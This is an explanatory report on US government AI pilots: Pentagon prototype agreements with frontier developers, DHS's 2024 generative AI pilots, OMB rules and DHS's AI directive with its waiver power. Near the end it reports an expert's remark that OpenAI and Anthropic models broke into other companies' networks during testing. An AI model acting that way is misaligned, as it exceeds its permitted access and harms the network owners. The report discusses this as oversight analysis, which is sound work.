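# Government pilot programmes with frontier AI developers: what they involve and what public scrutiny they need

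## What a government pilot with an AI developer is

Defence, security and homeland agencies try out the most capable AI models under agreements with the companies that build them. In June 2025, for example, the US Department of Defense signed an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for prototypes of AI tools for combat and office work. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) puts its value at $200 million. The agreement runs for two years, and in February 2026 the two sides extended it to the military's classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI (2025) calls the arrangement a "pilot program".

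A pilot is a trial of a system, limited in time and scale, whose results should inform a decision on wider use, though agencies and companies use the word loosely. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose models. In a pilot, the developer may sell the government a finished product, build something new, or hand over its product for inspection. Much of the confusion about these deals comes from treating them as one thing, when the rules on competition, audit and publication depend on what the parties exchange.

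### Four kinds of pilot

In the simplest kind of pilot, an agency buys access to a model so that its staff can try it. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, offered agencies ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Such a trial shows whether staff use the tool and whether it saves them time. OpenAI says employees in a Pennsylvania state government pilot saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks, though it is describing its own product.

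An agency can also pay a developer to build a prototype, in which case it is paying for the developer's expertise as well as its software. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task over several steps instead of answering one question (CDAO, 2025).

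In a testing agreement, the developer gives government testers access to a model before its public release so they can try to find out what it can do, including what harm it could cause. The agency isn't deciding whether to buy anything. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's testing body, which became CAISSI that autumn.

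Finally, a developer may supply a model free to third parties that the government wants to protect, such as a water utility or a power company. The government encourages or arranges the trial, but the utility runs it and bears the consequences if the model gives bad advice.

One company can be in several of these arrangements at once, and the boundary between them shifts. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, as building on the company's earlier pilot. Three million civilian and military personnel use the platform, which is unusually many for a trial. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026 the Pentagon was announcing military versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for it.

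### The ordinary contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that covers how agencies advertise contracts, choose suppliers and pay them. Usually, the agency publishes what it wants, companies bid, and the agency picks a winner. A losing bidder who thinks the agency broke the rules can protest to either the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, or the US Court of Federal Claims. The award appears on USASpending.gov, the public spending website.

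Price checks are weaker than this suggests. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a 1962 law that makes contractors certify their cost data where there is too little competition to keep prices down. Congress has raised the law's threshold to $10 million and exempted "commercial items", on the theory that the open market keeps their prices fair. Chatbot subscriptions are clearly commercial items, so the exemption would cover them.

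The $1 offer ran through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of pre-negotiated GSA contracts from which agencies order. An auditor will find little to question in a price of one dollar, but the larger spending comes later. In September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month agreement, due to start on 1 October, under which agencies pay for ChatGPT according to use, at a 50 per cent discount. By then an agency that took the $1 trial has staff who are used to the product, so its bargaining position is weaker than at the start.

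### The other transaction agreement

The Pentagon instead made its awards to the four developers through "other transaction" agreements, which are binding contracts outside the FAR. Officials and the company negotiate the terms from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". Congress created the authority to attract firms that found ordinary defence contracting too slow or too burdensome. The department's spending commitments under these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the department to use them by default for its software acquisition programmes.

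The legal basis for prototypes is section 4022 of title 10, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. Its definition of a prototype project includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". So the developer need not invent anything: putting an existing model to a military use is enough. The department may then use the authority if any one of these conditions holds:

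- a "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project;
- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

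AI companies easily meet the first condition, significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for the OpenAI award, lists such participation and no outside funding. Toh and Ayoub object that the law defines "nontraditional" so broadly that very large contractors often qualify. GAO's figures support their objection, since Microsoft counts as nontraditional and had $1.7 billion in such agreements over four years.

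Larger agreements need higher approval. Above $100 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that the authority is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find it essential to critical national security objectives, and the defence committees in Congress must get 30 days' notice. A $200 million agreement needs only the first approval. The thresholds apply to each transaction, so the four awards of 2025 don't trigger the notice, even though they total $800 million.

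Section 4022 requires competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable", a weaker duty than the FAR imposes. Awards are also harder to protest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), GAO will generally hear only the complaint that an agency should not have used an other transaction. The Court of Federal Claims hears cases connected to a procurement, including those about a prototype that may lead to a production award, and the rest go to federal district courts. Solosky and McCarty (2026), in *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)*, find that such challenges are still increasing.

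An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the head of GAO examine the company's records, though some firms new to government work are exempt and the department can waive the requirement. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that these agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, and that their details are now behind a login on another federal site. The U.S. Code's *Research projects* also shields a company's proposal and confidential technical information for five years from requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records.

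### From prototype to production

A prototype agreement is commercially valuable because of the award that can follow it. If the department chose the participants competitively and they "successfully completed" the prototype, it may give them a follow-on production contract without a new competition, even if the original call for proposals never mentioned one. Follow-on production covers any work to produce, sustain or implement the results "for continued or expanded use", which for software can simply mean giving everyone an account. For awards above $100 million, a senior official must find the award essential to critical national security objectives and tell the defence committees. Section 4022 does not tie the size of the follow-on to the size of the prototype.

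Such awards are routine. The department's notice announcing the OpenAI agreement also lists a follow-on contract, worth up to $96 million, for Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. There was no competing bidder for that contract.

The word "successfully" is therefore important, and the department decides what it means. Its guide recommends setting clear criteria for success before selecting a prototype for production, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this is a best practice, not a requirement. HigherGov records the OpenAI award as competed, which meets the first condition on paper, but does not give the number of bidders. The department can judge whether OpenAI meets the second condition without having written down its criteria beforehand.

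A production agreement does not prove that the technology works. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, ran into hardware and software problems, and later cut the programme back. The department also cannot say how often prototypes lead to production. GAO found that it tracks production awards made as other transactions, about $2 billion in fiscal 2024, but not the ordinary contracts that grow out of prototypes. In GAO's sample of 18 weapon systems, ten planned to move to ordinary contracts for production, where the sums are larger, partly because the stricter rules would give officials a better view of the contractor's costs.

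### Agreements without payment

Testing agreements usually involve no purchase. The parties may sign a memorandum of understanding, which records what each intends to do, or a research agreement. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a "collaborative research and development agreement" with a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation. Under this type of agreement, a government laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how but doesn't pay its partner.

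Because the government buys nothing, the usual procurement checks don't apply. There is no competition, no losing bidder with a reason to complain, no price to audit and no award to record in a spending database. The public learns only what the parties choose to announce, even though early access to an unreleased model, or a briefing from government experts on where it is dangerous, may matter far more than buying a few thousand chatbot subscriptions.

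### Reading the money and the security grade

A pilot's price can be given as a ceiling, which is the most the agreement may cost, or as the obligated amount, which is what the government has legally committed so far. Headlines generally use the ceiling, which is larger. The OpenAI agreement had a ceiling of $200,000,000, of which $1,999,998, or one per cent, was obligated at signing. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) explained that many big Pentagon technology contracts guarantee only a small part of their headline value and leave the rest to options that the department may never exercise. The later record suggests that the OpenAI agreement is similar, although the article contrasted it with those contracts. By the end of March 2026, the agreement had been extended by a year, to June 2027, and the obligated amount had risen by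 one dollar.

The sum obligated under an agreement can understate how much is happening, because a developer may work at its own expense to win a customer, and money can arrive by other routes. Poulson found a $3.5 million contract for OpenAI to train staff at US Cyber Command. It was larger than the sum obligated under the famous agreement, but almost no one noticed it.

Impact Levels are the Defense Department's security grades for computing systems. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 covers secret data. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements also name a level 7 for more restricted networks. The grade describes how well a system protects its data, not whether the model's answers are right. Moving a pilot from level 5 to level 6 lets the model work on secret material, where fewer outsiders can see what it does.

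### Five questions to ask of any pilot

The label, the legal vehicle and the headline figure still leave most of what matters open. Five questions get at the rest.

1. What has the government paid or committed, and what could it owe if the trial leads to wider use?
2. What data passes in each direction? Under the Pentagon's four agreements, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) shows, developers may receive test datasets and briefings on military missions, and they brief the department in return.
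3. Who can limit the uses? The answer lies in the usage terms, the clauses on what the agency may and may not do with a model. OpenAI said in 2025 that every use had to fit its own policies. A clause permitting "all lawful uses" leaves the developer no say beyond what the law already forbids.
4. Who tests the system, against what standard, and who decides that it passed?
5. What does the public find out, and when? The OpenAI award got one paragraph in a daily list of contracts. More than 400 pages on the four agreements came out after The Intercept sued under FOIA, many of them heavily redacted. A government lawyer confirmed that one of those documents was the signed OpenAI contract, and within hours told the reporters to disregard the confirmation.

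### Speed and secrecy against public knowledge

The agencies have serious reasons to run pilots and to keep some details secret. Models improve within months, and a procurement that takes two years may deliver a product that the developer has already retired. A small trial is a cheap way to find out that a tool doesn't work. Officials also want to understand new capabilities before an adversary uses them, and the four agreements refer to helping the department "avoid strategic surprise". A full public account of which missions a model supports, and where it fails, would help a hostile intelligence service.

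The early knowledge governments gain may be unreliable because much of it comes from the developers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

The public has a claim to the facts about a pilot mostly because people need them to debate whether the government should work this way before the programme becomes permanent. Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot in which Google, Palantir and others built software to pick out objects in drone and satellite footage. It is now a permanent programme with its own line in the defence budget. Toh and Ayoub report that the military has used it to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine, and plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the system that grew out of it.

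How far the two claims conflict depends on the information. Secrecy about missions and network weaknesses is easy to defend, but it is harder to see what an adversary would gain from knowing the amount obligated, the standard a prototype has to meet or the uses a contract rules out. The government also based its redactions in the four agreements partly on corporate confidentiality, which protects the developer's business and needs a separate justification when the customer is the state.

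## Homeland Security's 2024 pilots and the rules that govern its AI now

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handles immigration, border control and disaster relief, and runs a large criminal investigation service. In March 2024 it announced three pilots of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (SecurityInfoWatch, *DHS unveils 'artificial intelligence roadmap' for testing AI technology's potential*, 2024). DHS said what each pilot was meant to achieve and promised results by the end of the year. This gave outsiders a standard for judging the pilots, but DHS reported most of the results in other terms.

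According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the department's offices sent dozens of proposals to its chief AI officer, who chose three. All three used large language models, and each team was to work with specialists in privacy, cybersecurity and civil rights.

Accounts of the pilots' cost conflict. McKay's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* describes "three $5 million" pilots, which would total $15 million. FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* puts the cost of all three at about $5 million, as do WORLD's *Homeland Security launching investigative AI programs* and The Daily Beast's *Department of Homeland Security Plans to Use AI in Operations*, which both took the figure from the New York Times. The total was almost certainly $5 million, and McKay's phrase looks like a misreading of that figure. An even split would give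 each pilot less than $1.7 million, but none of these accounts gives a breakdown.

FEDagent names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon as cloud computing suppliers, but does not match any developer to a pilot. Without that information, outsiders can't connect a good or bad result to a particular model, or tell whether a company that later won DHS business had done well in the trial.

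### Searching investigative reports

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) pursues drug smugglers, human traffickers and people who sexually exploit children, among others. Its pilot used a language model to summarise investigative reports and find related names and phrases across them. These reports contain details about suspects, victims and witnesses, so HSI's pilot handled the most sensitive data of the three.

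HSI used open-source models, which an agency can download and run on computers it controls. That suits police work, because the reports need not go to the developer. Meta was the only one of the three partners then known for releasing its leading models this way, so HSI may well have used Meta's.

DHS wanted quicker and more accurate summaries, and hoped they would help expose fentanyl networks and child abusers. In October 2024 it reported that open-source models had given HSI the flexibility to "experiment and measure effectiveness", according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden's AI order*. The article gives no measurements. In January 2025 DHS claimed that the tool had helped detect fentanyl networks and advance child exploitation cases, according to FedScoop's *DHS reveals new artificial intelligence playbook*.

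Those would be valuable results, but they are reported without the number of cases or a comparison with ordinary search software. Investigators might have found the same suspects a little later with the older software.

After the trial, HSI said it would continue testing open-source models. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports that HSI had nearly a dozen AI uses in operation by November 2026, including one that summarises and sorts tips from the public, but does not trace any of them to the 2024 pilot. Peter Hatch, a senior official in HSI's intelligence office, says in the article that whatever the agency uses to build a case may have to be produced in court, including staff prompts and the model's responses, so investigators must be able to check each output against its source. This is a stricter requirement than speed, and no published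 result shows how well the 2024 tool would have met it.

### Drafting disaster plans

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tested a model on hazard mitigation plans, in which local governments set out the disasters they face and how they will limit the damage. A community without an approved plan can't get certain FEMA grants. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* says these grant programmes allocated more than $3 billion in fiscal 2023, so a town without the staff to write a plan can miss out on a lot of money.

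Communities in two FEMA regions used the model to draft sections of their plans, drawing on public FEMA documents and existing plans, along with demographic and environmental data about the area. Little of this material was secret, and local officials would check the drafts. FEMA does not name the model or its developer.

FEMA wanted to streamline parts of the drafting so that communities could spend more time consulting residents, and DHS hoped that more places could then apply for grants. FEMA could easily have measured progress by counting the hours each plan took, the plans it approved and the applications that followed. DHS instead reported that "increasing user understanding of AI" and hearing from users were an important first step.

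That lesson is about preparing for a trial, and doesn't show whether the model saved anyone time or produced a plan that FEMA would approve. FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* concluded that FEMA still seemed to be at a preliminary stage, and gave next steps for the other two pilots but not this one.

### Practising asylum interviews

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides who may stay in the country as a refugee or asylum seeker. It first planned an application that would generate training material tailored to each new officer, including the law relevant to the job. According to FEDagent, the application was meant to help trainees retain what they learned, make more accurate decisions and need less retraining.

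In the version officers tried, the model played an applicant and the trainee conducted the interview. No real person's claim depended on the answers, so a mistake by the model could do little direct harm. Michael Boyce, who led the department's new team of AI specialists, wanted some mistakes. He pointed out that real interviews go through interpreters and that people get confused or leave things out, so an applicant whose story is not fully consistent is realistic.

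It's an ingenious use of a known weakness, but officers judge an applicant partly by whether the story is consistent. If a model's errors differ from those of a frightened person speaking through an interpreter, trainees may learn to look for the wrong signs. Checking for this would mean measuring the accuracy of their later decisions, which was one of the original aims.

DHS instead reported that the officers liked the tool and found it usable and accessible. That matters because staff avoid software they dislike, but people can enjoy a training exercise without deciding cases any better afterwards.

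At an event hosted by IBM in November 2024, an IBM executive called this pilot probably the most successful of the three by far, and David Larrimore, a senior DHS technology official, agreed. According to MeriTalk, which produced the event, Larrimore said USCIS was confident the tool would be effective for training in the long term. DHS and USCIS also said they were considering similar tools for other training. These were statements of intent made within weeks of the trial.

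### What the playbook adds

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before the change of administration, DHS (2025) announced its *Generative AI Public Sector Playbook*. The playbook presents the three pilots as case studies and draws advice from them for federal, state and local officials. Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* lists seven lessons:

- choose uses that serve the agency's mission;
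- win the support of senior leaders and follow the rules on AI governance;
- check what technical tools the agency already has;
- deal with safety risks;
- keep measuring how the system performs;
- hire and train people with the right skills;
- ask users for feedback.

Most of this advice would apply to any new software, but the points about cost and security are more specific. Some models are expensive to use through an agency's existing cloud contracts, and models the agency can download may be cheaper. Police agencies may need models that run inside a secure environment.

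One chapter of the playbook recommends "key performance indicators", figures chosen to show whether a system is working. The department's announcement gives no such figure for any of the three pilots, and neither do the FedScoop and Nextgov reports on the playbook. They report HSI's contribution to investigations, the officers' approval at USCIS and FEMA's first step only through description or praise. The numbers DHS publicised at the time mostly measured its own activity, such as the 31 specialists it had hired out of a planned 50 and the 158 AI applications it had in use.

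The most useful finding came from Larrimore, who said at the IBM event that the hardest part had been recognising that the department's data "was garbage". Staff had to work hard to put it into a form the models could use. Before signing a contract, another agency could check its own records and budget for this work. An evaluation that reports only the model's successes would leave it out.

DHS expanded its use of AI without waiting for firmer evidence. By January 2026 it had more than 200 AI uses under way, nearly 37 per cent more than the previous July, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, had added 25 of them.

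### Which uses need safeguards

The main rules for civilian agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how they are run. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) urges agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

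The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact. In law enforcement, they include identifying suspects, monitoring social media and tracking people's locations. In immigration, they include assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek entry or asylum. An official who decides that a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

Much depends on the phrase "principal basis". The interview trainer and the planning assistant would probably fall outside it. HSI's search tool is harder to classify. If an agent uses the model to find a report, then reads the report and acts on it, the model has only helped with the search. If the agent acts on the model's summary, the summary is much closer to being the basis for the action.

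The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, made a similar distinction for hiring in August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, a human signature does not by itself make a use lower-risk, and the official has to review the underlying record independently. HSI has classed some of its planned tools as not high-impact because their outputs only support decisions and staff review the outputs first. That reasoning is convincing if staff go back to the record. But a summary saves time by letting staff read less of the record, so the reasoning gets weaker as the tool saves more time.

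OMB requires seven minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. The agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it in use, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. It must also give people a way to appeal, where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public.

Two of these, testing and the impact assessment, bear directly on frontier models. Developers rarely give agencies their code or training data, so the memo lets an agency test a model by questioning it and studying its answers, or by sending the vendor test data and getting back the results. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, using figures or a qualitative analysis. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must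 sign it. Such an assessment would have covered much of what DHS left open about its 2024 pilots, although the memo doesn't require agencies to publish one.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the system. DHS has more than 50 high-impact uses, but it didn't post its account of their safeguards until July, as part of the public inventory of AI uses that civilian agencies must keep. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that Customs and Border Protection had also reclassified an identity-checking app for travellers as not high-impact. The agency gave no reason and deleted its earlier description of the app's safeguards. The safeguards for DHS's high-impact uses may have been in place in the spring, but outsiders had no way to check.

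### The exemption for pilots

A pilot need not follow the minimum practices if it meets four conditions:

- the programme is limited in scale and duration;
- the agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
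- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

Some exemption makes sense because agencies often run a pilot to find out how a system performs, and they can't supply all the evidence before they start. But the memo's wording leaves a lot to the agency's discretion. It sets no limit on the number of users or the length of a pilot, and it softens the last two conditions with "when possible" and "where practicable".

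The right to opt out also protects some people much better than others. A trainee at USCIS or a town planner can decline to use a chatbot. A person named in an HSI report has more to lose from a false match than the trainee has from a bad practice interview, but that person never interacts with the model, and HSI could hardly warn a suspect before searching the file.

The rules are also weak on publicity. OMB tells agencies to publish a summary whenever they waive a minimum practice or decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. It doesn't ask them to publish a pilot's certification or report the pilot's results. An agency could therefore run a trial on a sensitive task, keep a proper internal record and comply without telling the public how the trial went.

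The memo's safeguards for high-impact uses don't bind the intelligence agencies. None of the memo applies to AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes classified military and intelligence systems, so it has little bearing on the Pentagon's work on classified networks.

### The terms of purchase

OMB's companion memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers how agencies buy AI. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. It, too, excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

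Under the firmest term, contracts must permanently bar the vendor from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The vendor may collect and keep agency information only when the work reasonably requires it. In a pilot like HSI's, these terms would stop a developer from using case files to improve a commercial product unless the agency allowed it.

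A second group of terms deals with lock-in, where a customer finds it too difficult or expensive to change supplier. Contracts must contain protections against it, such as an obligation to help a successor take over, data in a form that another company can use, rights to code written for the agency, or clear prices. These measures make it technically easier to leave, but they do less about the habits that staff form during a trial such as the $1 ChatGPT offer.

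OMB also requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, so that it can check the vendor's claims. The agency must choose the test data for its own independent evaluations. That data should resemble the data in real use, and the vendor should not have access to it, because a vendor that saw the test beforehand could tune the model to pass. A contract must not stop the agency from sharing the results internally, but the memo does not protect a right to publish them.

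Frontier models change often, so a result from a spring trial may not hold for the version staff are using by autumn. The memo encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before installing a new version, and to restore the old one if the new one falls short. Unlike the ban on training with agency data, this is only a recommendation.

In December 2025 OMB issued another memo, M-26-04, specifically on language models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains that new solicitations must require models to be truthful and politically neutral, and that an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. A company that resells another developer's model may also have to disclose the instructions and filters it has added, which could help an agency work out why the product behaves differently from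 the underlying model.

### What Homeland Security forbids its own staff

DHS also has a directive, 139-08, that governs its own use of AI. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, the first version, issued in January 2025, banned staff from relying on AI alone to take law enforcement action or deny someone benefits. It also banned them from using AI for unlawful or improper profiling, or for unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring of individuals.

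A revised version of the DHS AI policy took effect in September 2026. It covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, which OMB's safeguards leave out. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DHS kept the ban on large-scale monitoring almost unchanged. The ban still covers only "improper" monitoring, so someone has to decide what counts as improper.

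In the month the revision took effect, ICE awarded $125 million to Thomson Reuters Special Services for work that would let the agency monitor a million people and try to identify criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. The ban also covers improper predictions of future behaviour. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's own information office would check any AI used under the contract against the directive, so the agency that wants the system will make the first judgement on whether its use is proper.

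DHS also still bans relying solely on AI for arrests, searches, penalties and refusals of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports a clarification that using AI for support, such as translation or transcription, does not count as relying solely on it. That is reasonable for routine paperwork, but a mistranslated answer in an asylum interview can decide the case. OMB's memo is more careful because it presumes that translation is high-impact when the conversation directly informs an agency's decision.

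The new directive's requirement for human oversight also applies only to uses classified as high-impact. The old directive required oversight for AI that affected rights or safety, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. If an office now decides that a tool isn't high-impact, neither OMB's minimum practices nor the directive's oversight requirement applies to it.

### The power to waive the rules

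The most disputed change lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI". The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and record the technical and operational reasons. The directive also requires any waiver to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that a rule with "its own off switch is not a rule". He objects that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts that the stated limit will help much, because a competent official can write a justification that explains away any conflict with other policies.

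Waivers are not unusual, and a department that responds to hurricanes and terrorist attacks will meet cases its rules did not foresee. OMB also allows waivers, but on stricter terms. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for one specific application after finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. DHS could have attached similar terms to its own waiver without losing flexibility.

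How much the limit protects depends on which rule the officer wants to waive. It has force for OMB's minimum practices, because those are government-wide policy and the officer would have to go through OMB's process to waive them. A waiver also cannot permit discrimination that a statute forbids.

The limit does much less to protect the department's own bans. OMB's memo contains no list of forbidden uses. It allows agencies to monitor social media and track locations with safeguards, so a DHS waiver for large-scale monitoring need not conflict with it. A waiver would not make unlawful monitoring lawful, but the ban also covered monitoring that was lawful yet improper, and there a waiver can remove the only rule against it. The limit is looser still for national security systems, because OMB's two memos of April 2025 don't apply to them and only statutes, regulations and separate security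 policies remain. Neither MeriTalk nor Wilkinson reports that the officer has used the power, but there is no duty to announce waivers, so the public might not learn of one.

The revision also changed the job of the chief privacy officer, the official best placed to object. The officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now has to ensure that it "complies" with them. This matters when DHS combines several sets of records that it holds lawfully. The combination may reveal far more about a person than any one set did, and so erode privacy without breaking a rule. The officer had grounds to object to that under the old wording, but the new wording covers only the rules in force, some of which the chief AI officer can waive. The officer can still rely on the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created the post and requires its holder to assure that technology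 does not erode privacy protections. A departmental directive cannot repeal that law.

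## The Pentagon's four prototype agreements of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" but did not name any missions. By contrast, Homeland Security had told the public what each of its 2024 pilots was for.

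More details emerged in September 2026, when the news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers. It had obtained them through a FOIA lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The papers include the original agreements and later amendments, but the government blacked out much of the text. The readable parts show that the department was buying advice and staff time as well as software, and that it expected to tell the companies a good deal about its missions and plans.

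### What the announcements left out

OpenAI got its award in June, a month before the others. In its announcement, OpenAI gave mostly administrative examples: helping service members and their families get health care, making sense of data on programmes and purchases, and supporting cyber defence. But a defence official, discussing the same award, told DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, that talent from companies like OpenAI was critical for building the workflows needed to increase "Joint Force lethality", as well as efficiency.

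Both descriptions are accurate, since the agreement covers "warfighting and enterprise domains", but someone who read only the company's version would have expected an administrative project. According to the contract papers, all four agreements are meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

When CDAO announced the awards, it was already giving staff access to general-purpose models through the Army's language model workspace and several of the department's data platforms, so chatbot access was a smaller part of the deal than it seemed. The awards added prototypes designed for military tasks and staff from the developers to help build them.

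Early reports also got the type of agreement wrong. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described the awards as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the government sets a maximum value and places orders as needed. The Department of Defense's June notice called OpenAI's award a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) uses the same words for the other three awards, and Anthropic used nearly the same term in its announcement. The July list also includes several indefinite-delivery contracts, such as one for maintaining an air force base in Oklahoma, so the department distinguished between the two types.

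The mistake matters because a reader who relied on the article would expect the stricter competition and protest rules of the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

The department's July notices do not name xAI. They list Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, which the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics also named as a recipient in *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control*. The four agreements have consecutive numbers, and AIQ Phase's has the same value and purpose as the others. xAI almost certainly took its award through AIQ Phase, but neither the notice nor the spending record links the two. The department could have made the link clear by adding the developer's name in brackets.

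### What $200 million means

The other three companies each got $1,999,998 at signing, the same sum as OpenAI. The total for all four was just under $8 million, or one per cent of their combined ceilings. The department's own notices gave the sums, but a defence official declined to tell DefenseScoop directly whether the department had made any awards under the deals.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the public spending record for Anthropic, gives the potential value of the whole agreement as $1,999,998 and describes it as fully funded. The records for Google, *HQ08832590013*, and AIQ Phase, *HQ08832590015*, have the same entries. Based on these figures, the ceiling only leaves room for work that the department may add later.

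These three records date from August 2025, so the department may have committed more since. A more recent HigherGov record for OpenAI shows almost no change by the end of March 2026, even though the department had by then extended the agreement to its classified networks. The Intercept also found that amendments had added to what the companies must deliver. The companies could be doing the extra work without extra payment, the department could be paying through other contracts, or the record could be out of date.

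For OpenAI's smaller agreement with US Cyber Command, by contrast, HigherGov shows the whole $3.5 million obligated in October 2025, the month the agreement began. HigherGov lists this agreement as a prototype too, but describes it only as "AI platform training".

### What OpenAI agreed to do

OpenAI said it would help the department "identify and prototype" uses for its models. That is a reasonable way to start with a general-purpose model, but it means the two sides signed the agreement before they had settled what the prototype would be, which made it hard to set a standard for it to meet.

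OpenAI also sends engineers and policy experts to take part in tabletop exercises, in which people play through an invented situation and discuss the decisions they would make. Such an exercise could show, for example, that officers under time pressure accept a confident but wrong answer, which a written test of the model would miss. Company staff also brief the military on how well the newest models perform and how other organisations use them.

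Another task is "risk forecasting", in which the developer predicts what dangers its next models may bring. The contracts' stated reason is that the leading developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can foresee the next wave of models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the forecasts published so far contain little evidence. In her view, they dwell on an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence, which suit the companies' interests. She also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such firms were fit to design safeguards.

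Those disclosures also support a limited version of the task. The developers have the models first, so they often see a new danger first, and the department should ask them about it. But because the companies have a conflict of interest, the department also needs outside testers who can challenge the forecast.

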